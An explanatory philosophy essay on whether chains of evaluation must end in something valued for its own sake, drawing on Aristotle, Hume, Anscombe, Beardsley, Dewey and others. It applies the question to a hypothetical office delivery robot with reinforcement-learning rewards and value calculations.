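# Can valuing sensed states for themselves end the chain of evaluations in an artificial agent?

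## What does it mean for one evaluation to rest on another, and for the chain to stop?

People value many things because of something else, such as money for what it buys and medicine for the health it brings. These evaluations can form a chain, each resting on the next, and philosophers since Aristotle have asked whether such a chain must stop at something that people value for its own sake. The same question arises for artificial agents, which are programs and robots that choose actions based on what they rate as good or bad. A designer has to decide which ratings to build in and which to leave for the agent to work out. One proposal is to end the chain at a sensed state, which is a condition of the agent or its surroundings as registered by one of the agent's own sensors, such as a battery reading. In a related proposal about people, the philosopher John Pollock held that their evaluations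 ultimately rest on "situation-liking", a general feeling of liking one's present situation.

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building might value reaching its dock because docking charges the battery, and value charge because charge allows deliveries. ("Values" here means that the robot's control program rates some states higher than others, and these ratings guide what it does. The word implies nothing about feelings.) Why does the robot value deliveries? Its designer may simply have assigned a positive number to "parcel delivered". There may be a further link, and the robot values deliveries because customers then press a button marked "satisfied". Or the only answer may be that the company earns money from deliveries.

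The answer about money differs because it may be true without corresponding to anything in the robot. *Valuation* (Krude, 2025) describes a tube with a small water tank that keeps a houseplant watered. The device releases water to keep the soil wet, and it keeps the soil wet so that the plant survives. The explanation ends there because somebody installed the device to keep the plant alive. But that purpose belongs to the installer, and nothing in the tube or the tank represents a plant. An owner's purposes therefore don't settle where an agent's own series of evaluations ends.

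### Pursuing a state and rating a state

The robot example contains both a goal chain and an evaluation chain. In a goal chain, the agent pursues each goal for the sake of the next. The robot heads for the dock to charge, and charges to deliver. In an evaluation chain, the agent rates each state good or bad because of how it rates the next. The two chains are easy to confuse here because they occur together.

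Having a goal takes more than valuing something. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock describes a goal as a type of situation that the agent values and believes will not, or may not, come about unless it does something. A robot sitting on its dock with a full battery rates its state highly but has no goal of getting there. It may also rate a quiet corridor above a crowded one, because crowds slow it down, but have no means of clearing the corridor and no plan to try.

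Some agents have evaluations and no goals at all. A Markov decision planner, a standard design in artificial intelligence, starts with a number for every possible state of its world and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. From these it computes the best action to take in every state. Pollock points out that such a planner has no use for goals. He also thinks that it could not cope with the real world. If only 300 yes-or-no features of the world mattered, there would be 2³⁰⁰ states to consider, or about 10⁹⁰, and he cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ for the number of elementary particles in the universe. A real agent therefore has to pick out a few features that it can change and that usually make things better, and these become its goals. (Learning systems now get around much of this difficulty by estimating the values of states instead of listing them, so the numbers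 tell against exhaustive planning more than against planning without goals.)

On this view, goals keep the search for plans manageable, and evaluations determine whether a plan is good. A plan can reach its goal and still be a poor one. Pollock imagines wanting a bowl of vanilla ice cream when a playful friend will provide it only to someone who first eats a dill pickle. The goal is unchanged, but the ice cream is now worth much less. Likewise, we can know that the robot docks to charge without knowing how highly it rates docking at noon with a queue of parcels waiting.

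### For its own sake

Something has instrumental value when it is valuable because of what it leads to, and final value when it is valuable for its own sake. Both terms also apply to the value an agent gives to things, whether or not the agent is right. A stopping point is a state whose evaluation does not depend on the evaluation of any other state.

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) introduces intrinsic value by asking why it is good to help people in need. The answer it gives is that it is good for their needs to be met, perhaps because this brings them pleasure. We can then ask what is good about pleasure. At some point the answer will be that the thing in question is just good, and its goodness does not derive from the goodness of anything else.

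When we say of something that "it just is good," its value can still depend on facts. Someone who thinks a pleasant experience is good for its own sake can still say it is good because it is pleasant. Its pleasantness is a plain fact about the experience, not a further good that the experience serves. Similarly, suppose the robot's designer writes in a rating of +1 for any battery reading above 80 percent. That rating depends on the reading and on what the designer typed, but on no other rating in the robot, so the chain stops there. The designer no doubt had a reason for typing it, but that reason belongs to the designer's own chain of evaluations.

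Some links in an evaluation chain do not run from a cause to its effect. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the case of Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, test results can be good because they show that a patient is healthy, although they do nothing to make the patient healthy. Similarly, the robot might rate a green lamp on the dock as good because the lamp indicates that the dock has power. That rating rests on the rating of charge, but switching on the lamp would not give the robot any charge.

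The older term for final value, "intrinsic" value, is misleading because it suggests something more specific. In the tradition of G. E. Moore, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, such as its parts and shape, and not on its relations to anything outside it. Philosophers long assumed that this was the same as value for its own sake. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) argues that we need to separate two contrasts that are often conflated. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns where a thing's value comes from, while the contrast between final and instrumental goodness concerns whether the thing is an end or a means. For example, Korsgaard says that a gorgeously enamelled frying pan may be good for its own sake, but only because of the part it plays in somebody's life.

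Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, agree with that conclusion and give a better argument for it. Their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer values the dress because it was hers, which no inspection of the fabric would reveal. *A Distinction in Value* argues that a wish to feel connected to Diana may well explain how the admirer came to value the dress, but that this does not make the valuing instrumental, because someone who idolises Diana does not simply find the dress useful as a means to that feeling.

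They also object to Korsgaard's talk of the "source" of a thing's value, because "source" could mean either the features that make the thing good or whatever makes those features count. In their chess example, the position on the board makes a move legal, but only because people have agreed on the rules. The same distinction applies to designed agents. The designer's decision makes a battery reading count in the robot's ratings, but the ratings respond to the battery's level. Pointing to the designer therefore does not show that the robot values charge for the sake of something else.

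Not everyone accepts the split between intrinsic and final value. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, objects that its defenders use "final" in several senses, and thinks the best of these is "ultimate", meaning that the value does not derive from the value of anything else. Tucker also suggests that what has value in such cases is often a wider state of affairs. If two people's friendship is good only when it makes them happy, then what has value is their happy friendship, and the happiness is internal to it. This redescription is reasonable, but a stopping point needs only the "ultimate" sense, which both sides can accept. A robot might rate "more charge than a minute ago" as good without regard to any further state. Because the rating depends on a comparison with an earlier reading, a strict Moorean would hesitate to call the present reading intrinsically good, but the chain of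 evaluations still stops there. The Stanford Encyclopedia keeps the traditional word "intrinsic" while noting the dispute. On that usage, intrinsic valuation means giving a state final value, whatever properties the value depends on.

### Computation, motivation and justification

The question of where the chain stops can be about the agent's computation, its motivation, or what would justify its pursuits. Arguments about final value often shift between these three meanings.

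The question about computation is what stops the agent's calculation. After a few months in the building, the robot may have stored a rating for the dock, and from then on its program looks the number up without considering charge. A time limit would also stop the calculation. Neither would give the dock final value. Pollock calls a value "primitive" if the agent stores it and cannot compute it from the other values in the same store, and "basic" if it does not derive from any value at all. He argues that people's primitive values derive from more basic ones. Finding the stored value where the calculation stops is therefore not enough to find the end of the chain.

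Motivation concerns what explains the agent's behaviour. One way to find out is to break a link in the chain and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose somebody disables the dock's charger and gives the robot plenty of time to learn this. If the robot stops visiting the dock, its rating of the dock rested on its rating of charge. If it keeps visiting for months, either it has come to value the dock for its own sake or something other than a rating is driving it, such as a fixed routine. Telling these apart takes further tests, because finding a stored number labelled "dock" would not show which explanation is right.

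Justification concerns whether there is good reason to pursue the state at all, and facts about how the agent works don't settle that. Langton distinguishes the ways people value things from the ways things have value, and shows that the two can vary independently. A miser values money for its own sake, though its value is only instrumental. A child loves a tattered teddy bear that has no value of any kind. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew what it could do. A robot whose evaluations stop at a full battery could, like the miser, be valuing for its own sake something that has only instrumental value. Pollock sets out to explain how evaluation works, not what is really of value, though he admits some sympathy for the idea that explaining the first might lead to the second. To get from the need for calculation to end somewhere to the conclusion that sensed states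 are worth having, an argument would need at least two further steps, from computation to motivation and from motivation to justification.

### Reward, value and discounting

Evaluation chains can be described closely in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to accumulate as much reward as possible. The value function estimates the total future reward from a given state. This estimate is always relative to a policy, a rule for choosing actions, because what follows a state depends on what the agent does next. A lecture at Vanderbilt University (2019) described reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run.

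In *The Evaluative Mind*, an introduction for philosophers, Haas (2023) gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans is not rewarding, but it has high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Haas describes reward as the "intrinsic desirability" of a state. This is helpful but not strictly accurate, because reward determines what training favours, and a trained system may or may not come to value the reward itself.

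The definition in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simply adds up the rewards that the agent can expect from its starting state onwards. In practice most systems also use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a reward for each step of delay. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the result as the present value of future rewards, much as an accountant might. For a robot whose next state is certain, the value of a state *s* is then

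V(s) = R(s) + γ V(s′)

where R(s) is the reward in that state and s′ is the state that comes next. (If several states might come next, V(s′) becomes an average weighted by their probabilities.)

Suppose that the robot receives a reward of 10 for handing over a parcel and 0 for everything else, that γ is 0.9, and that the run ends with the delivery. The robot is in the corridor, one step away from the dock. A step later it will have a charged battery, and a step after that it will hand over the parcel. The values are easiest to work out backwards:

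| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the parcel | 10 | 10 |
| Charged | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| At the dock | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| In the corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 |

These values form an evaluation chain. The dock has a value of 8.1 only because being charged has a value of 9, and being charged has a value of 9 only because the delivery has a value of 10. The 10 comes directly from the reward R(s), which does not depend on the value of any other state. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another reading of the discount factor, in which the agent has a probability of 1 − γ at every step of dropping permanently into a "death" state with no further reward. On that reading, the robot in the corridor has a 72.9 percent chance of reaching the delivery, and 72.9 percent of 10 is again 7.29.

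A reward does not have to be attached to a sensed state. Haas notes that in machine learning, researchers design the reward to convey what they want the agent to achieve, and they can attach it to anything they can measure, including a parcel changing hands. Animals have no one outside them to assign rewards in this way. Haas quotes the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who argue that an animal's rewards are sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple, and that the animal must assign their value itself.

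A designer could build the robot similarly by removing the reward for deliveries and giving it a reward of 1 at every step when its gauge shows the battery above 80 percent. The dock would still have instrumental value, but the value of charge would no longer depend on deliveries, because the chain would stop at the gauge. Whether the robot would deliver any parcels depends on whether deliveries help keep it charged. If the staff gave it a fresh battery after each round and left the dock switched off, it would have a reason to make its rounds. If the dock worked all day, it could earn the maximum reward by staying there.

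## Why think that chains of goals and evaluations must stop?

The argument that such chains must stop began as an argument about what people pursue. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that some crafts serve others. Bridle-making serves riding, and cavalry riding serves strategy, which aims at victory. He then argues that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series of choices would never end and desire would be "empty and vain".

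For goal chains, the argument runs like this:

1. Whatever people pursue, they pursue either for its own sake or only for the sake of something else.
2. If they pursued everything only for the sake of something else, each goal would lead to a further goal, without end.
3. In that case their desires would be empty and vain.
4. People's desires are not all empty and vain.
5. So people pursue at least one thing for its own sake.

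The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Aristotle does little to defend. A general whose chain of goals never ended could still get the bridles, the cavalry and the victory. But the general would never reach anything wanted for itself, because each thing would be wanted only for the sake of the next. This is plausible, but it is already a claim about how the general rates these things, not just about the order in which the general pursues them.

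The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because even if "at least one thing" is desired for itself, other chains could still never stop. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, notes that commentators usually credit Aristotle with the stronger claim that every pursuit aims at something desired for itself. To reach that claim, we need to assume in premise 4 that none of a person's desires are empty, and then apply the argument to each chain. That assumption may be false, since people sometimes keep pursuing things long after they can no longer say why.

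Hume put the argument as a series of questions in an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. If we ask why he wants to be healthy, he will say that sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. He might instead say that he needs his health to do his job, his job to earn money, and money to get pleasure, but he can't give a reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume concludes that one thing can't always be a reason for desiring another, so something must be desirable "on its own account". His larger aim was to show that reasoning alone cannot supply our ultimate ends, which have to come from sentiment.

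The man's answers begin with a goal, staying healthy, and end with an evaluation, since he would hate pain even if he could do nothing about it. For evaluation chains, the argument becomes:

1. An agent rates some states as good or bad.
2. Each of these ratings either rests on the agent's rating of another state or does not.
3. A rating that rests on another gets all its force from it. If the agent were indifferent to the second state, it would be indifferent to the first.
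4. If every rating rested on another in this way, none would have any force to pass on.
5. So the agent rates at least one state as good or bad without relying on its rating of any other state.

Hume supplies premise 3 earlier in the same appendix, where he says that if we were indifferent to an end, we would be equally indifferent to the means. The same holds for the delivery robot. If the designer cuts the reward for handing over a parcel from 10 to 0, the dock's value falls from 8.1 to 0, and every other value in the chain also falls to 0.

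The second version covers more than the first. It applies to states that the agent rates but does not pursue, like the quiet corridor that the robot prefers but cannot bring about. Its chain can also continue after the chain of goals has ended. Handing over the parcel may be the robot's last goal, but the robot may rate the handover highly only because a customer usually presses the "satisfied" button afterwards. The second version also explains what the end of the chain is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about goodness, saying that the underived goodness at the end is the source of the goodness of everything before it.

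A chain can also continue past something that has final value. Aristotle thinks people choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for their own sake, since they would choose each even if nothing resulted from it, but also for the sake of happiness. Suppose the designer restores the reward for deliveries and adds a reward of 2 for reaching the dock. The dock's value is then 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. The 2 does not depend on any other rating, but the 8.1 still depends on the delivery.

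### Does every chain stop at the same place?

Even if every chain stops, it doesn't follow that they all stop at the same place. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, gives the example of fathers. Every father has a child, but there is no child that all fathers have. Logicians write "for every" as ∀ and "there is" as ∃, so for chains *c* and states *s* the two claims are:

∀c ∃s (c stops at s): every chain stops somewhere.

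∃s ∀c (c stops at s): there is one place where every chain stops.

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. Logicians call the mistake of inferring the second from the first a quantifier shift.

The philosophers Peter Geach and Elizabeth Anscombe both accused Aristotle of this mistake. In Green's paraphrase, Anscombe (1957) criticises Aristotle's proof in *Intention* for moving from the claim that every chain of means and ends must stop somewhere to the claim that there is one place where they all must stop. The accusation is understandable, because Aristotle argues that people do not choose everything for the sake of something else and, in the same sentence, arrives at "the chief good", in the singular.

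Aristotle's defenders reply that the sentence is conditional. If we desire some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of that end, and if we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, then that end is the chief good. On this reading, Aristotle does not try to derive the first condition from the second. Vranas, building on an earlier paper by Michael Wedin, shows that the two conditions work together. Suppose that people pursue everything else for the sake of happiness. Then happiness is the only thing they might not pursue for the sake of something else. By the second condition, there is at least one thing they do not pursue for the sake of something else, so it must be happiness. Honour could not be another end for whose sake people pursue everything else, because they would then pursue happiness for the sake of honour, which they do not.

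Neither condition is enough on its own. If people pursued two ends for the sake of nothing further, they would not pursue everything for the sake of either one. If they instead pursued everything for the sake of each of two ends, they would pursue each of those ends for the sake of the other, and the chain would never reach an end pursued for the sake of nothing further.

Green thinks that Aristotle merely states the first condition at this stage and defends it five chapters later, when he argues that people always choose happiness for itself and never for anything else. Vranas finds the beginnings of a separate argument for it nearby, in Aristotle's ranking of the crafts. Bridle-making comes under riding, riding under strategy, and strategy under political science, whose end is supposed to include the ends of all the others. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* offers a more modest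 reading, in which Aristotle has in mind a branching tree of activities with one highest end, and leaves open that other trees may have other highest ends. Another defence, in *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021), relies on the wording of the conclusion in one manuscript.

The defenders probably have the better reading of the sentence, since the accusation requires ignoring the "and" that joins the two conditions. Among them, Vranas holds that Aristotle overlooked chains that circle back on themselves, while Green holds that he meant to rule them out. But none of them derives a single end from the regress argument alone. The single end comes from the ranking of the crafts or from Aristotle's beliefs about happiness. Someone who accepts the regress argument but rejects both of these can allow any number of stopping points.

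Hume seems to have accepted several end points. Both of his chains end in pleasure or pain, but in the next appendix he argues that some desires have to come before the pleasure of satisfying them. A hungry person wants to eat, and the pleasure comes from having eaten. Someone without vanity takes no delight in praise, so the desire for fame cannot have started as a desire for the delight that fame brings. Once people have had the pleasure, they may come to want that too. He thinks the same may be true of wanting a friend to be happy.

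According to Anscombe, we can ask people what they want something for until they give a "desirability-characterisation", a description that shows what is desirable about the thing. After that, the question no longer makes sense. Anscombe also allows for variety, since no particular description of this kind is compulsory, and quotes the Latin tag *bonum est multiplex*, roughly "the good is of many kinds". Anscombe does think that there must be some chains of reasons, because if people's only answer to "Why are you doing that?" were "For no particular reason", there would be no such thing as intentional action.

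A designer has even more freedom, and could give the robot independent ratings of +10 for a delivered parcel and −4 for bumping into someone, and a third for a full battery. The robot could have a separate underived rating for every state it can distinguish, in which case it would have stopping points but no chains. The regress argument requires only that there be at least one stopping point, so it gives us no reason to prefer a battery reading to a delivered parcel as a stopping point.

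### Does anything really have final value?

Some philosophers have drawn a conclusion about what is valuable, and not only about what people value. They argue that since some things have instrumental value, there must also be things that have final value. Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, claims less than this. On Tanner's view, the argument does not prove that there is intrinsic value. What it proves is that we cannot think about moral value without the *idea* of intrinsic value. (In the terms used here, this is the idea of final value.)

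This caution is justified because the bolder argument assumes that some things really do have instrumental value, which a sceptic about final value can deny. Medicine causes health, but that makes medicine valuable only if health is valuable or leads to something that is. So the sceptic can agree that instrumental value depends on final value and conclude that neither exists. The sceptic then has to stop calling medicine valuable, or admit to not meaning it literally. Tanner's claim is consistent with this position. We can't think of things as useful in the way we normally do without thinking of something as worth having for itself, but it could still turn out that nothing is.

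For a robot, the starting point is less controversial because it concerns how the robot works. We can find out whether the robot rates the dock highly because of the charge it gets there. If it does, we can then ask where its ratings come from, but the answer will also be about how the robot works. The robot can have a stopping point without having the idea of final value, just as it can add two numbers without having the idea of arithmetic.

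People's chains of goals and evaluations can also stop at something that does not justify them. Anscombe discusses the statement that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Someone who says this has answered the question "What for?", and asking it again would be pointless, but we can still attack the reasoning. In a milder example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a villain called John is healthy. His health is good for him, and this is not because of anything further. We might agree with that and still think it bad that he is healthy.

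### The planner that stalls

A more practical form of the argument concerns what an agent needs in order to plan. Imagine a planner that controls the body of an early human and can predict where each course of action would lead. It should plan a hunt because the body needs food and will die without it. The body's death matters, perhaps, because the planner would then cease to exist. But a system that only models and compares scenarios has no stake in its own survival unless something gives it one. If every reason is just another outcome, the planner stalls because it has no basis for choosing.

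If the designer sets all of the delivery robot's rewards to 0, the robot would not necessarily stall. It would rate every action equally, and most programs would break the tie by taking the first action on the list or picking one at random. The robot might keep moving all day, and might even end up on the dock, but it could not choose to go there on the basis of what docking leads to.

Information alone does not give a planner a reason to act. A planner could read from its gauge that the battery is at 3 percent, correctly predict that it will shut down before noon, and still have no reason to prevent the shutdown. It also needs to rate the reading, or something the reading bears on, as good or bad. Ending the chain at a sensed state therefore requires a rating as well as a sensor, because a sensor provides only the reading.

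If the planner has several objectives, hunger may favour one plan and fear another, and something has to decide between them. If a higher objective does this, we can ask what that objective rests on, so the same problem seems to remain.

This is correct if the objectives all derive their value from something else, because adding more of them then only lengthens the chain. But if hunger and fear each supply an underived rating, the planner already has two stopping points. It still needs a rule for combining the ratings when they conflict, but that rule is not a further state for the agent to value. Suppose that a robot rates a prompt delivery at 10, a late one at 7 and bumping into someone at −4. The crowded corridor is quick but carries a 50 percent chance of a bump, so it is worth 10 − 2 = 8 on average. The empty corridor is slow but safe, so it is worth 7. The robot takes the crowded corridor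 without valuing addition as an end or as a means. If a bump counted for −8, the crowded corridor would be worth only 6 and the robot would take the empty one. It is difficult for the designer to choose numbers that get the trade-off right, but the chain stops whichever numbers are chosen.

A simpler remedy is to give the planner a single overall objective. An objective function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent chooses whatever it expects to score highest. Some writers use the stalled planner to help explain why evolution gave people feelings, and they claim that an objective function could not have ended the regress.

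This is mistaken as a claim about the regress, because an objective function is itself an underived evaluation. A chess program may rate a knight highly because knights help to win games, and it may rate winning highly because it was programmed to maximise wins. Its rating of winning doesn't rest on any further rating in the program, and the program can still choose moves.

We could still ask why a planner should care about its objective function. But this pictures the planner as standing apart from its own ratings and needing to be won over to them. A program that chooses by comparing scores does not need another reason to go by the scores. If it did, a feeling would need one too, and we could ask why the planner should care about pain. The natural reply is that pain moves us whether or not we have a reason to let it. An objective function that controls an agent's choices has the same kind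 of grip on them. (One that sits in a file the program never consults has none, and is just more data.)

The better argument against an objective function concerns what evolution could have built. Evolution modifies animals that already have reflexes and drives, and each generation has to survive with whatever it has. No organ measures an animal's reproductive success from moment to moment, so evolution had no such measurement to connect to a planner. Even with one, an instruction to spread its genes would be of little use to an animal that could not work out from this alone when to eat and whom to trust. Evolution could build separate signals for hunger, thirst, pain and fear, whether or not they also had to be conscious.

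These are good reasons to expect an animal's evaluations to stop in several places, many of them in the body. They do not apply to a robot, because its designer can assign a value of 10 to each delivered parcel from the start.

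## Could everything be valued only for what it leads to?

The argument about evaluation chains assumes that if every rating rested on another, none would have any force to pass on. Several twentieth-century philosophers rejected this premise. If it is false, an agent could value everything for what it leads to, and its chains would not need to end.

An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the example of someone who wants to give their sister penicillin only because they expect it to cure her pneumonia. Could an agent value everything the way this person values penicillin?

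### Knowing that health is useful

Monroe Beardsley argued in 1965 that all value is extrinsic, meaning that things have value only through their relations to other things. He opposed the regress argument, which he paraphrased as the claim that things can't all have borrowed their value, so something must own its value outright. He replied that this can't be a purely formal proof, because one can say without contradiction that some things have instrumental value and that nothing has value in itself.

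The philosopher Earl Conee examined this dispute in his 1980 doctoral dissertation and again in *Instrumental value without intrinsic value?* (Conee, 1982). The dissertation points out that a claim can be obviously true without following from definitions, as "red is a colour" seems to be. The claim that nothing can have instrumental value unless something has intrinsic value may be another example.

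Beardsley's better argument is that we can know some things to be useful without having any view about what is good in itself. His opponents might say that we could not know this unless we also knew some things to be good in themselves. Beardsley answered with the example of good health. We learn that health is useful by seeing that healthy people can get on with their pursuits, while people in poor health run into difficult problems and are less able to solve them.

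We could learn about the delivery robot in the same way. A technician who watched it for a week would see that it makes its rounds when charged but blocks the corridor when its battery runs out. The technician would conclude that charge is useful to the robot, without knowing whether its chain of evaluations ends at deliveries or at the customer's "satisfied" button.

But the technician has learned only that charge helps the robot do whatever it is trying to do. Conee accepts that this is a familiar kind of usefulness, and that we can recognise it without knowing of any final good. Any effective means is useful in this sense, though, whether or not the end is worth anything, as lockpicks are to a burglar. To know that health leads to something *good*, we would also have to know that it is good for people to be free to get on with their pursuits, which Beardsley assumes in his example.

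A chain of evaluations can also depend on something we don't know about. Similarly, a shopkeeper may know from experience that a customer's cheques always clear without knowing where the money comes from, but the cheques still clear only because there is money behind them.

Beardsley went further and held that even if something had intrinsic value, we could never know it, so the idea could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value calls this overreaching, since something could have such value even if we couldn't know it. The claim about knowledge is also implausible for a robot's values, since we can change one rating in its program and see which others change with it.

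### Practical people and endless series

Paul Taylor tried to describe a world in which the chain of evaluations never ends. People there would judge things good only as means to certain ends, those ends good only as parts of larger wholes, the wholes good only as means to something further, and so on. Nobody would do anything just because they enjoyed it. Taylor called this a world of "practical people", who know how to get things done but have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

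Conee objects that Taylor tells us only what these people *judge* to be good, and judging things useful does not make them useful. This objection is fair if we are asking what is really valuable, but it has less force if we are asking what an agent can value. That second question is about the judgments themselves, which Taylor seems to have described without contradiction.

But Taylor's own description creates a different problem for him. An agent's ratings are supposed to guide what it does. If the practical people have no reason to do one thing rather than another, their ratings don't guide them, and it is hard to see what it means to say that they approve of all these means and wholes.

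Gilbert Harman, writing in 1967, also saw nothing inconsistent in an infinite series A, B, C and so on, in which each member is desirable only because the next one is. He offered a diagnosis of why people think such a series is impossible. Suppose that every state has some amount of basic value, which may be zero and which does not come from anything else. To find the overall value of a thing *x*, we multiply the basic value of each state *y* by the probability of *y* given *x*, and add up the results:

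overall value of x = sum over all y of [ P(y given x) × basic value of y ]

If charging gives the robot an 80 percent chance of making a delivery with a basic value of 10, and nothing else has basic value, then charging is worth 8. If no state has positive basic value, every term in the sum is zero or less, and nothing can have positive overall value. The regress argument therefore succeeds if a function of this kind exists, but Harman doubted that one does. He also argued that several theories of what has intrinsic value could explain the same judgments about what is desirable, so choosing one would be arbitrary.

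The first doubt is reasonable about people but much weaker for a robot that plans by adding up rewards, because somebody wrote down its reward function, which plays the part of Harman's basic values. The second point still applies to robots. In the earlier worked example, the reward of 10 for handing over a parcel gave being charged a value of 9. A robot with a reward of 9 for being charged and nothing for deliveries would give the same values to being charged, the dock and the corridor, and would differ from the first robot only in how it rated the handover. Someone watching the two robots travel to the dock could not tell which one valued charge for its own sake.

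### Ends that change on the way

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey argued that ends and means form a continuum, in which any end we achieve becomes a means to, or a cause of, what happens next. Critics replied that without some ultimate end to judge by, we would face an infinite regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains, he answered that we can't judge an end's worth until we know what achieving it will take and what will follow.

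The encyclopedia illustrates this with someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge the ditch is narrow at one end, the walker has poor balance, and a fall would cause serious injury. A hungry-looking bear is on the far side. These obstacles make the lake much less attractive, so it would have been irrational for the walker to decide what reaching it was worth before considering how to get there.

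Dewey is right about this, and Pollock makes a similar point with his case of the ice cream that comes with a pickle. (A complete inquiry of Dewey's kind would take more computing than most robots can spare, but that is a practical limit.) Still, the log and the bear make the lake less attractive because the walker does not want to be hurt or eaten. A walker who was indifferent to both would find the lake as attractive as before.

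Dewey accepted that deliberation needs something like this to work with. He distinguished prizing something from appraising it. Prizing a thing means liking it in a way that involves a tendency to act, and this may take no thought, as when a baby turns towards a voice. Appraising it means asking whether it is worth prizing, given what it costs and what it leads to. He wrote that appraisal has a limit in "the brute act of holding something dear".

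That counts as a stopping point because the walker's rating of injury does not rest on any other rating while the walker decides what to do. Dewey would add that it need not remain one. We can later appraise something we now simply prize, and appraisal can change what we prize. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a man who usually cares more about whether a suit is cheap and durable than whether it is stylish. When he needs a suit for job interviews, he thinks about what it is for, gives style more weight, and comes to prize style more than he did before.

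A designer could build something similar by letting the robot revise its rating of a full battery based on experience. But the robot would need some other rating to judge whether a revision was an improvement. It could later revise that rating too. If it tried to revise all its ratings at once, it would have no basis for preferring one change to another.

Dewey accepted that things can be enjoyed for themselves. In *Democracy and Education* (*Chapter XVIII*, on educational values, online at Owl Eyes), he holds that every school subject, arithmetic as well as poetry, ought at some time to be a good that pupils appreciate on its own account, and that pupils who have never appreciated a subject this way will be worse at using it as a means to other things. But he rejected the idea of a value that holds regardless of context. That is a claim about how durable and general final values are, and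 someone can accept it and still think that every evaluation chain has to stop somewhere.

### Webs of values, and tools valued as tools

If an evaluation chain can't go on for ever, perhaps it can loop back on itself. McShane (2009), in *Environmental Ethics*, observes that the demand for a final value assumes a "foundationalist" theory of justification, on which some claims must support all the others. In the theory of knowledge, foundationalism's main rival is coherentism, which holds that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together. McShane suggests that values might work the same way. They could all be instrumental, each defined by its contribution to others, in a web with no infinite regress.

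Some environmental philosophers like this picture because it resembles an ecosystem. McShane (2007), in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, quotes Anthony Weston's proposal for "a kind of 'ecology' of values" in which each value depends on others. Weston objects that intrinsic value suggests an oddly atomistic world, where things have value independently of everything around them. McShane defends intrinsic value as a claim about how it makes sense for us to care about a thing. On that reading, much of Weston's objection does not apply, because people can care about a forest for its own sake while knowing that it depends on rain.

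The web is more plausible for beliefs than for values. Two witnesses who tell the same story support each other, because each gives us some reason to believe the other. But suppose a woman keeps a car only to get to work, and works only to pay for the car. Her reasons fit together, but if she cares about nothing else that the car or the job brings, they give her no reason to carry on, because she could give up both and lose nothing she wants.

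Alternatively, an agent might value usefulness itself. Korsgaard suggests that people value luxurious instruments for their own sakes, but only if the instruments are useful (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Can instrumental value be intrinsic?*, Dorsey (2012) defends the related view that instrumental value, which he treats as a disposition, can sometimes be a form of intrinsic value.

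A designer could easily build a robot that values every position for what it leads to, by rewarding it at each moment according to how many rooms it could reach in the next five minutes. The robot might not care about any of the rooms. Its rating of a position depends on the number of rooms it could reach, not on how it rates those rooms, so every position is a stopping point by the definition used here. The regress arises only when an agent's rating of one state depends on its rating of another.

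### When preventing harm is enough

Conee thinks that much of this dispute comes from the different things people mean by "instrumental value". Some of these meanings require that something good in itself exists, and others don't:

| A thing has instrumental value if it ... | Must something good in itself exist? |
|---|---|
| leads to something good in itself | Yes, by definition |
| generally helps to bring about something that people seek | No |
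| makes something good more likely | No |
| leads to something good on balance, or prevents something bad on balance | No |
| leads to something good on balance | No |
| leads to something good on balance, leaving out all the good that consists in preventing harm | Yes, but this takes an argument |

The definition in the top row answers the question too easily. Something could be good in itself but have effects so bad that it is neutral overall, and then bringing it about would have no obvious use.

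The row about likelihood comes from Harman, who held that we call a thing desirable because of what it would make more likely. A medicine that improves a patient's chance of recovery has value in this sense even if the patient never recovers, so the good that gives it value need never exist. Conee doubts that this is a familiar sense of "desirable". If a gift of ten dollars would in fact have only terrible results, he sees no sense in which it is desirable, however likely it was to do good. Conee may be right about what is valuable, but an agent has to evaluate things by their likely results. The robot must rate the dock before it finds out whether the charger is working. Its chain of evaluations can stop at deliveries even if, through bad luck, it never completes one.

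The most important point in the table is that preventing something bad can be valuable even if nothing good ever comes of it. In Conee's example, a Dutch boy plugs a hole in a dike and prevents a catastrophe. A treatment that eases the pain of a disease is valuable in the same way, whether or not the patient goes on to enjoy anything. Whatever brought the boy to the dike also had instrumental value, because it led to his plugging the hole. So something can lead to a good on balance even in a world where nothing is good in itself.

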